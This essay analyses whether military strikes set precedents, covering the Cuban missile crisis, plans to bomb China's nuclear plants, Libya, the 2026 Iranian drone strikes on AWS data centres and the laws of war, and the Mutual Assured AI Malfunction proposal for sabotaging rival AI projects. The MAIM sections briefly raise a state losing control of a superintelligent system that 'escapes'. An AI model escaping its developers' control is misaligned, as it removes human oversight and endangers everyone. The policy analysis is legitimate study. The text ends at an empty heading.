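*Towards ‘world support’ and ‘the ultimate judgment of history’* (Colman, 2019) reports that Chayes gave another reason in his own book on the crisis. Pleading self-defence would have suggested that the United States thought national discretion, not international law, governed the situation. Both reasons concern what other governments could do with the American claim. The comparison with Turkey also helped keep the United States from taking the matter to the UN before it acted.

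Fear of precedent therefore changed the justification, and it may also have somewhat influenced the choice of means. Chayes's office advised that any blockade, air strike or invasion needed OAS approval first. Consulting twenty governments would have given away a surprise attack, so the advice all but ruled out the harsher options. Kennedy's advisers spent a morning on the legal arguments before settling on a course. But those who wanted a blockade stressed the law, while those who wanted an air strike played it down, which suggests that many had chosen their side for other reasons. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, said that law did not apply in such a situation.

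Chayes, who had every reason to want the law to matter, called the decision "over-determined" because so many considerations favoured a milder response. He thought the remote possibility of a few Soviet missiles hitting American cities constrained Kennedy very strongly, which is a fear of retaliation rather than of setting a precedent. A Soviet attack on the missiles in Turkey would have been harder to classify, because it would have been retaliation for an American attack on Cuba, but Moscow could also have defended it with an American reading of Article 51.

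There is no sign that precedent affected whether the United States acted at all. Colman reports that Kennedy told congressional leaders he would go ahead with a blockade even if the OAS refused to support it. He admitted that the blockade would then be illegal, and said he might consider declaring war in that case. The OAS then supported him unanimously.

American officials also wanted to set a precedent of their own. Colman describes the "quarantine" partly as an attempt to establish in law a limited blockade that fell short of war. But Richard Gardner, at the US mission to the UN, wrote privately that a blockade could not be justified "by its selectivity or by using some other name". The law professor Quincy Wright thought the quarantine clearly illegal, according to *Remembering Abe Chayes on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Opinio Juris, 2012). Most American lawyers defended it, but Chayes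 said they generally preferred the self-defence argument that he had tried to avoid.

### China's nuclear plants, 1963 and 1964

American officials next considered bombing the plants where China was developing its first atomic bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces the debate in detail through declassified records. Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the plants. In December 1963, after his death, the military chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. The attack would have needed so many flights that they suggested looking at nuclear weapons as well.

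Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed a study of the options in April 1964. He saw real advantages in a raid, above all that it would remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb of its own, and perhaps Japan's. But he had several objections:

- American intelligence might not have found all the plants.
- China would rebuild, probably underground, so a raid would gain only four or five years.
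- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- Critics would accuse the United States of racism, of refusing to accept China as a major power and of risking a war.

He does not seem to have argued that another state might copy the raid. Burr and Richelson had to work from summaries and a censored set of conclusions because the study itself was still classified, so he may have mentioned it in passing, but it was not one of his main objections. When officials worried about imitation that year, they feared that other countries would follow China in building a bomb.

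On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it was better to let China test its bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". He approved the decision the same day. They left open an attack if the United States and China were already fighting, and a joint preventive attack with the Soviet Union. The joint option is good evidence that fear of setting a precedent did not hold them back. A raid by both superpowers would have set at least as strong a precedent as a raid by one, but with less political damage and less danger of a wider war. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

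Averna's decision rule fits these events even without q. B was small, because the raid would delay a Chinese bomb by only a few years and because Robert Johnson had concluded in an earlier study that a nuclear China would behave cautiously. China could retaliate in Asia, so r × L was large. q × L was small, because a state that copied the raid was unlikely to attack American plants, which China could not reach.

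Legitimacy did affect the discussion. Robert Johnson thought other countries might accept an attack if China were openly violating a worldwide arms control agreement or had intervened in Laos or Vietnam. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises a later memo in which Johnson warned that the political damage from a pre-emptive strike would last a long time. A government can worry about losing other countries' support without expecting any of them to copy its strike.

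American restraint did not set much of an example either. In August 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear programme, although Burr and Richelson say it is unclear whether Moscow meant to carry out the threat.

### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 a NATO-led coalition was preparing to bomb Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's government was fighting a rebellion. American officials considered first hacking into Libya's air defences to cut the links between the early-warning radars and the missiles that threatened NATO aircraft. They decided against it, and the coalition attacked the air defences with aircraft and missiles instead.

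That October, the New York Times reported that officials and some military officers had opposed the cyberattack partly because Russia or China might treat it as a precedent. James Lewis, a Washington think tank analyst who was not one of the officials making the decision, told the paper that the United States did not want to be the first to "break the glass" on such warfare. Nextgov's *White House considered cyberattacks against Libya* (2011) repeats his remark.

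Of the decisions considered here, this one comes closest to being driven purely by fear of precedent. The officials named Russia and China, which the attack would not have harmed, and Libya presumably had little ability to retaliate in kind. But according to AFP's *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war* (2011), they also doubted that they could organise the attack in time, or that President Obama could approve it without notifying Congress. The Washington Post reported instead that the debate never reached the White House and that officials simply concluded bombing would be more effective. If the Post was right, they would have rejected the cyberattack even without the concern about precedent.

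At most, fear of setting a precedent changed how the United States attacked the air defences. The Security Council had authorised force in Libya, so the worry was about using a new weapon rather than creating a new excuse for war. Even a small fear can affect a choice like this, because B is only the advantage of one method over another. Suppose destroying the radars by bombing is worth $10 billion and disabling them by hacking is worth $11 billion, since it puts fewer pilots at risk. A $2 billion precedent cost for hacking would make bombing the better choice, but it would be far too small to stop the attack altogether.

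Jack Goldsmith doubted that the precedent would have mattered even that much. In Brookings' *Quick Thoughts on the U.S. Government's Refusal to Use Cyberattacks in Libya*, he calls the officials' assumption prudent but possibly misplaced. He argues that Russia and China hardly needed encouragement, and that if they later cited Libya, it would probably be as a pretext. He adds that others had already broken the taboo, citing Stuxnet, Russia's cyberattacks during the war with Georgia, and reports that Israel used a cyberattack to disable Syria's air defences when it bombed the al-Kibar site in 2007. The reported Israeli operation was very close to what the Americans had considered for Libya.

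He seems right that q was small, but the officials may have sincerely held back because of a danger they overestimated. It is less clear how their restraint was supposed to restrain anyone else. Russia and China could reciprocate only if they knew about it, and the story came out seven months later, through mostly anonymous officials.

### Warnings that did not stop the strike

In other cases, governments used force despite warnings about precedent, including their own. The German foreign minister Klaus Kinkel warned against setting a precedent in Kosovo in 1998, and Germany joined the bombing the following spring. NATO responded to the concern by keeping its justification narrow. Unconfirmed reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. If they are correct, Washington had also used a cyberweapon against Iran before it hesitated to use one in Libya. In that case, either nobody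 raised the question of precedent over Iran or the concern did not prevent the attack.

John Brennan went furthest, accepting in 2012 that other nations might copy American drone strikes, but the strikes continued. The high standards he proposed in response would slightly reduce the harm from setting that example while keeping the full benefit of the strikes.

The decision rule may explain why Kinkel's and Brennan's warnings had so little effect on the decision to use force. NATO's members did not expect anyone to bomb their capitals in the name of a persecuted minority. The United States had no armed groups on its territory that a foreign power was likely to attack with drones. If others followed these examples, the victims would probably be weaker states, such as Georgia. Governments that do not expect to be victims can care about the precedent and still find it easier to change what they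 say about a strike than to give it up.

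## The attacks on data centres in the 2026 Iran war

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing arm of the American company Amazon. These were probably the first deliberate attacks on commercial data centres in any war. They came after the fighting had started, so they set only a limited precedent for other governments.

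### Who bombed data centres first

Amazon said drones "directly struck" the two Emirati sites and another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). AWS groups its data centres into zones with separate power and cooling, so that a region can keep running if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

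Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran also claimed the US military used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that it is highly likely Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose.

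The earliest reported strikes on data centres in Iran came on 5 March. Hickey and colleagues write that US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran that day "in response", but they do not identify the buildings or say who described the bombing as a response.

There is more evidence about a second strike, on 11 March, when a missile hit a building in Tehran that belonged to Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. Accounts of the building differ. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) says the strike destroyed the bank's digital security centre, and The Jerusalem Post calls the building its data centre. The Reuters report in ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) calls it an administrative building, and IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran,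 IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) calls it a branch.

Going by these dates, Iran struck Amazon in retaliation for the attack on the country as a whole, not as a response in kind. The United States and Israel had a stronger basis for claiming that they were responding in kind in Tehran, though there is no clear record that either government did so.

Iran nevertheless presented the bank strike as a new kind of attack. A military spokesman called it "illegitimate and uncommon" and said the enemy was forcing Iran to target economic interests. The same day Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guards, listed dozens of sites in the region as enemy technology infrastructure, including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google. The complaint makes sense if the building was an ordinary bank branch, but if it was a data centre, Iran had carried out the same kind of attack ten days earlier.

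### April to November

On 1 April Iranian missiles struck the headquarters of the telecoms company Batelco in Bahrain, which housed AWS equipment. The next day the Guards claimed to have attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 are building near Abu Dhabi.

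In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* describes this as retaliation for an attack on Darkhovin, the site of an Iranian nuclear project, so Iran was again not claiming to retaliate in kind. Nobody has confirmed the strike. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS's whole Bahrain region had been unavailable since April, so there may have been little left to destroy.

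In September AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved to other regions or could rebuild from backups. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) reports that AWS expects to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

A ceasefire agreed in June soon collapsed, and American forces have continued to strike Iranian targets occasionally. On 12 October, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made a new threat in an interview on Iranian state television (PressTV, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets, including data centers*, 2026). He repeated it to CNN in late November. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying that Iran could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century"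 by attacking data centres linked to the United States. He named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. Analysts who spoke to CNN expected such strikes to hurt mainly the Gulf economies, not the American one.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once a war is under way, the law of armed conflict governs the choice of targets. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets a two-part test. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building that fails either part is civilian, and nobody may attack it. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty,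 but the same test binds them as customary law.

Whether a data centre qualifies as a military objective depends on its current use and its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply this test in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs AI systems for an army in the field would qualify. Having once been used to train a military AI system would not be enough.

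An owner's military contracts do not make a particular data centre a lawful target either. Amazon shares a large Pentagon cloud contract with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but an attacker has to know what the building itself does. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* makes the same point about bridges and power plants, which an attacker must assess one at a time. It seems the sites on Tasnim's list were chosen because American companies own them, which does not meet that requirement.

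There is no public evidence of what the struck sites did for any army. The Pentagon normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so it probably wasn't storing secret files at Amazon's sites in the UAE. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more plausible that the sites ran AI, since armies want computing power close to the fighting to avoid delays. The US military reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, during the campaign. Claude depends heavily on Amazon's data centres, but it is not known which ones it was running on.

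On the prevailing view, which is also the position in the Pentagon's law of war manual, an attacker in doubt must treat a building as civilian. The attacker does not need absolute certainty, and how much doubt is acceptable depends on factors such as the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. But the attacker must make this assessment before it strikes, so Iranian state television gave a poor explanation when it said that Iran bombed the sites to find out what they were for. If Iran really did that, it did not know beforehand that they were lawful targets. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran suspected military use. If the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to be put to one, the strikes were unlawful.

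Rezaei's threats are harder to defend. He spoke of ruining the American economy, but a purely economic or political advantage does not count as a military one. Many of the data centres he had in mind are still under construction, so Iran would need reliable evidence that an enemy's armed forces were going to use them.

Iran might find some support in American doctrine. The United States holds that a state may attack things that sustain the enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for the war. Most states reject this view because it would make almost any productive business a target. But a government that wanted to bomb data centres for their economic value could cite it against the United States. The doctrine may also be the best argument for the strike on Bank Sepah, if the attacker hit the bank because it pays soldiers' salaries.

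### Buildings with both military and civilian users

Suppose Averna and Borland are at war. A commercial data centre in Averna has 10,000 servers, and Averna's army uses 500 of them to select targets. The majority view is that this makes the whole building a military objective. There is less agreement about what the law requires Borland to do about the other 9,500 servers.

The United States and Israel hold that the loss of those servers does not count against the attack, at least where Borland cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that Borland must not attack if the loss would be excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. Borland must also look for a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation against the army's servers alone. The difference matters most when Averna has copied its military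 data to other sites, because destroying one copy would then gain Borland very little.

On both views, Borland has to consider harm to people in and around the building and foreseeable physical harm further away, such as to patients in a hospital that depends on the data centre. It generally doesn't have to consider disruption to services like a banking app. Borland may find these effects hard to predict, since outsiders seldom know which services a data centre supports. Averna also has a duty to keep its military computing apart from civilian systems where feasible.

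Mehr News Agency's *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, an Iranian analysis of the Gulf's AI projects, argues that a data centre loses its civilian immunity if it serves both the economy and military aims. That is close to the American and Israeli position. Those two governments can still argue that Amazon's sites had no military use, but if the sites did have one, they would have weak grounds to object to the damage to Amazon's non-military customers.

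The same rules could eventually apply to the sites where companies train AI models. The Intercept asked the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos about an Amazon data centre in Indiana whose chips helped build Claude. He said it might be a lawful target if engineers were currently using it to refine a model for military operations.

### The separate question of who may go to war

These rules do not determine whether Iran was entitled to attack the UAE, or whether the American claim of self-defence against Iran is valid. The law of armed conflict applies equally to an aggressor and its victim, so a state can bomb a lawful target in an illegal war or commit a war crime while defending itself. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore leave the legality of the war aside. They observe, however, that Iran began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain when it bombarded them on 28 February, so even proof that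 Amazon's buildings had a military use would not show that Iran had any right to use force on Emirati soil.

Official protests mostly concerned that broader question. The Security Council's March resolution against Iran responded to the whole bombardment of the Gulf states and Jordan, so it is weak evidence of what Council members think about data centres as targets. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that Bahrain's Interior Ministry blamed an Iranian attack for a fire, but the ministry was reporting damage, not making a legal argument.

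Other reactions were practical. The UAE is considering spreading out a major AI data centre project and putting parts of it underground. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, advise technology companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites and to separate military work from civilian work, though they admit that many companies cannot yet separate the two.

### Attacks on data centres in Russia and Ukraine

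RUSI predicted in its analysis of the Gulf strikes that others would likely follow Iran's example. By October 2026 both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war were hitting data centres. NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company* reports that drones set fire to a site at Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, after a month in which Russia had struck data centres and telecoms sites in Ukraine. Yandex said in 2021 that Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers it used to train its main AI model. IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia* reports that a second Yandex data centre, in the Kaluga region, came under attack the day after the Sasovo fire.

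Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have cited Iran's Gulf strikes to justify these attacks. An article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, suggests that Iran opened the way for them, but the sequence is poor evidence of imitation. Both countries had already extended their attacks to refineries, ports and warehouses, so data centres were an obvious next step. Ukraine may also have been responding to Russia. It is also uncertain whether Ukraine meant to hit the data centre at Sasovo, because it stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

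### A precedent for choosing targets

A government already at war can now cite the Gulf attacks to justify attacking a rival's commercial data centres, but it has little need to, because the existing test already allows it to attack a data centre that an enemy army is using. Iran alleged that the data centres had a military use, and did not claim a right to bomb civilian ones. By the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, a state that argues this way confirms the rule protecting civilian data centres, even if its facts are wrong.

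The strikes are much less useful as precedent for a government that wants to start a conflict by bombing a data centre. The military-objective test determines what a state may attack during an armed conflict, and gives it no right to begin one. Iran struck Amazon's data centres after the United States and Israel attacked it, and Rezaei made his threats conditional on another American attack. A state that struck a rival's data centres in peacetime would first have to justify using force at all, and showing that the rival's army used the servers would not be enough.

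## Whether a first strike on a rival's AI data centres would license strikes on one's own

The Gulf attacks came during a war, but in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to threaten each other's AI data centres even in peacetime, and think these threats could help prevent a war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang is a technology executive.

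### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Their argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that no great power would wait to see which happened. Each would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build it, and would hold back from its own attempt because it expected sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

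The threats escalate in steps, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think the physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To make the arrangement safer, they want states to agree on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They also favour an understanding that nobody will fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972.

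MAIM is designed to permit strikes in both directions. A government that accepts it also accepts that rivals may disable its own projects if it tries for dominance. MAIM therefore does not support a government that wants to sabotage its rival and then pursue dominance itself.

### Whether a bid for dominance is an attack

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a paper for RAND, an American research institute. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote the RAND paper's objection that threatening to sabotage a superintelligence project is "unilateral and coercive", and reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act and can count as an act of war, and that a threat of sabotage can be a proportionate way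 to preserve the balance of power.

Under the UN Charter's narrower test, a state may act in self-defence only if an armed attack has occurred or, on some readings, is imminent. Training an AI system on one's own soil uses no force against anybody. The reply therefore works best as a claim that a state may act at its last effective chance to defend itself. If superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others, they could not defend themselves afterwards, so a state that waited for the attack would in practice have given up its right of self-defence. The United States rejected a similar argument over Osirak in 1981, and the State Department's Legal Adviser put a version of it in a footnote in April 2026.

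The case for striking first also depends on facts that nobody has yet. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, because AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, China could steal the leading models, and nuclear forces might survive anything the AI could do to them. When they wrote, they put China only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow very quickly after an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They might be right, but a government that bombed on this basis would be relying on a forecast of how quickly that research will progress.

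Self-defence is even harder to invoke against the danger that a state might lose control of its AI, because a state whose system escapes has not attacked anyone. A plea of necessity would fit better, but governments have largely stopped using it to justify force.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to adapt. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that opinion would have to move a long way, because governments now treat AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as completely unacceptable.

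MAD is a poor guide to whether opinion will move that far. It was a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which fits fairly easily with a right of self-defence. MAIM is a threat to act first, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge when they compare it with the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. People who came to tolerate MAD did not, by doing so, accept threats to strike first. Most states have no leading AI project of their own, and they could accept or reject a right to strike first. Some might welcome it as a way to stop a future hegemon, while others, such as the Gulf states, host foreign data centres that it would expose to attack. If enough states accepted the right, every state would have it, including the first striker's rivals.

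### A treaty that would authorise strikes

One published draft of a treaty to ban superintelligence includes an article meant to permit such strikes. Article XII states that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". A party with credible evidence that a state is breaking the ban, or is about to, could take "Protective Actions" against it, up to military attacks on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use them to seize territory or change a regime.

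The attacker must also publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits. In it, the attacker must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, and commit to stopping under stated conditions. A council set up under the treaty reviews each action afterwards.

Unlike strategic silence, citing Article XII would give other governments a definite claim that they could accept, reject or test against the facts. Its conditions would also restrict imitators, as NATO's list of factors was meant to do over Kosovo. A government that bombed a rival's data centres and then kept the territory could not plausibly cite the article. But the attacker still judges the evidence first, and the council reviews that judgement only after the strike.

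Article XII then bars parties from treating a proper Protective Action as a provocation, answering it with reprisals or sanctions, or calling it aggression or a justification for using force. For a target that has signed, this might work as consent given in advance, since a government may allow foreign forces to act on its soil. Lawyers dispute whether such consent still holds if the government objects at the time of the attack. Without consent, the clause conflicts with the rule that states cannot set aside the ban on force by treaty, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under any other treaty.

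Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. If Averna and fifty other states sign the treaty and Borland does not, Averna's bombing of Borland is still an armed attack, and Borland keeps its right of self-defence. States outside the treaty are also the most likely targets, because a government that intends to build superintelligence has strong reasons not to join.

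The bar could still hurt Borland indirectly. Allies that had signed the treaty would have promised not to retaliate or impose sanctions on Borland's behalf, so Borland might have to respond alone. If nearly every state ratified the treaty, that would also be strong evidence that they accept a wider right of self-defence, and it would come much closer to changing the law than any single strike could. The wider right would cover the signatories too, because Article XII applies to both parties and non-parties.

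### What a leader and a follower would lose

The decision rule applied earlier to Averna's chemical plants also applies here. A strike's benefit, B, must exceed the expected loss from retaliation (r × L) plus the expected loss from precedent (q × L), where L is now the loss from an attack on the striker's own data centres.

By one recent estimate, China has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that could fall to around 9 percent if it loses more of its access to foreign chips. The United States has far more. Suppose that a leader has 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and a follower has 14 percent, and that losing its main data centres would cost the leader $500 billion and the follower $100 billion. Suppose also that a strike by either raises the risk to its own data centres by 30 percentage points through retaliation and by another 2 through the example it sets.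 The leader's share, the costs and the probabilities are invented.

| | Leader strikes | Follower strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if its own data centres are hit (L) | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected cost of retaliation (r × L) | $150 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected cost of precedent (q × L) | $10 billion | $2 billion |

The leader has more to lose than the follower, and setting a precedent costs it five times as much. But retaliation costs the leader fifteen times as much as the precedent does. Fear of precedent therefore changes the leader's decision only if the strike is worth between $150 billion and $160 billion, and the follower's only if it is worth between $30 billion and $32 billion.

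The table gives both states the same r, which probably overstates the follower's ability to strike back. A 2026 model of attacks on computing power treats a Chinese first strike on American AI infrastructure as almost infeasible. China would have to hit more sites than the United States would, with forces less able to operate far from home, and it would damage the chip supply its own projects depend on. A leader that expects little retaliation has less reason to hold back from striking, however much it has to lose.

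RAND's work on preventive war is consistent with this. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that affect the pressure to attack early and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that at least matches humans. A version of the study titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and finds a low absolute probability of war. It finds attacks to preserve a monopoly on AGI relatively more likely than attacks to prevent one. MAIM is mostly about followers sabotaging a leader, so this suggests that its supporters may be focusing on the wrong country. One possible explanation, under the decision rule, is that a state that already has a monopoly has something very valuable to keep and may be able to protect its data centres,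 which lowers r and q together.

The benefit of a strike may be smaller than either side assumes. In the 2026 model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays its arrival by more than three years, even when the attacker keeps destroying new data centres as they open. The defender rebuilds, gives most of its surviving chips to its leading company and keeps improving its software. A multi-year delay requires attacks on several dozen sites. These results assume that the defender keeps racing and that AI systems greatly speed up AI research. The delay could be longer if research went more slowly, or if investors stopped paying for data centres that might be bombed. In 1964 Robert Johnson argued against bombing China's nuclear plants partly because it would gain only four or five years.

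Other RAND researchers would rather make AI projects harder to knock out. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Under the decision rule, resilience lowers the attacker's benefit, which should discourage an attack. But it also lowers L, so a state that could ride out an attack would have less reason to worry about retaliation or precedent before attacking. Hendrycks and his co-authors want large data centres to stay vulnerable, which keeps L high for everyone. That makes reciprocity a stronger restraint, but it also means more damage if restraint fails.

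### A rival that fears for its survival

The result is very different for a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Suppose the follower values its independence at $50 trillion, sees a 20 percent chance that the leader's project will end it, and believes a strike would halve that risk. B is then $5 trillion. The $2 billion cost of precedent is too small to change the decision, and so is the certain loss of every data centre the follower owns.

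Only the risk of a wider war could deter such a state. If a war would cost it $100 trillion, it should hold back when the chance of war is above 5 percent. If the strike buys only a delay and cuts the risk to the state's independence from 20 percent to 19 percent, the strike's benefit falls to $500 billion, and a 0.5 percent chance of war is enough to deter it. Wildeford and Delaney's main doubt about MAIM is that the risk of war can deter the state threatening the strike. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

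In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance of Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if both premises hold, a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and the attacks include cyberattacks, which he thinks are much more likely than missile strikes.

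A government that expects to lose its independence would strike whether or not anyone had done so before, just as several states considered bombing a rival's nuclear plants long before Osirak. A precedent could matter more to a government that is worried but unsure. Delaney thinks it may be psychologically and institutionally difficult for China to begin such attacks, because physical strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. He adds that they would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. An earlier American strike on another country's data centres would presumably also make it easier for China to begin.

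Fear of being copied restrains a state with no advanced AI even less, because it would lose little if its own data centres were struck. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot compete in AI any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Such a state would worry about retaliation against its cities and armed forces, but it could ignore a precedent for striking data centres.

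Threatening a strike may not make it unnecessary, either. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues argue that stopping an AI project leaves its owner about as badly off as suffering the attack, since the project is gone in both cases, so the owner might as well carry on and hope the threat is a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a series of escalating threats would still slow the project and push the owner towards less dangerous methods. If Rehman and colleagues are right, states relying on MAIM would have to carry out their threats more often, and each strike would give other states another example to cite.

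A leading state could instead try to reduce its rival's fear. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think preventive war is especially plausible if states will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate their adversaries. Delaney doubts that the United States could make such a promise binding, because the usual international pressures would no longer work on a country that had already won. He suggests that the United States could build the promise into its AI systems by making them refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he expects it to be reluctant to do so.

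### Whether the striker's own projects would be covered

If the United States bombed Chinese data centres and claimed a general right to stop dangerous AI, it would have to say what makes a project dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, and think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing their successors on their own. But they also write that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies. If the United States adopted this red line, China could use the same definition to justify a strike on AI projects in California.

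Even more states could make a claim based on the danger of losing control. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a state's allies would have reason for grave concern if it began a recursion, because they too would be in danger. On that basis, Britain or France would have as good a claim against an American project as China would.

American lawyers could narrow the right to strike by limiting it to secret projects, military projects or states that refuse inspections. Each condition would rule out strikes on some rivals, but it would also apply to the United States. A rival could most easily justify striking a secret American military project or one that had refused foreign inspectors.

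A state that strikes first might also keep its claim vague. Delaney, like Wildeford before him, finds no clear point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, since a country can keep adding chips and training slightly larger systems. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can be ambiguous, and that domestic law works well with words such as "reasonable". That is a fair point about deterrence, because a rival unsure of the limit may stay well short of it, but it is less reassuring about precedent. "Reasonable" works in domestic law because a court decides what it means. Between states, the next attacker would usually decide for itself, and a vague standard would leave the first striker unable to show that its own projects fall outside it.

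A state therefore risks least by claiming the general right if it has no such project or is willing to give it up. The draft treaty takes this approach, since its parties would renounce superintelligence before claiming a right to stop others. A government that wants to stop its rival's project and continue its own would have a stronger legal position if it called its case unique, although calling Kosovo unique did not stop Lavrov from comparing Crimea with it.

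### Covert sabotage and the same in return

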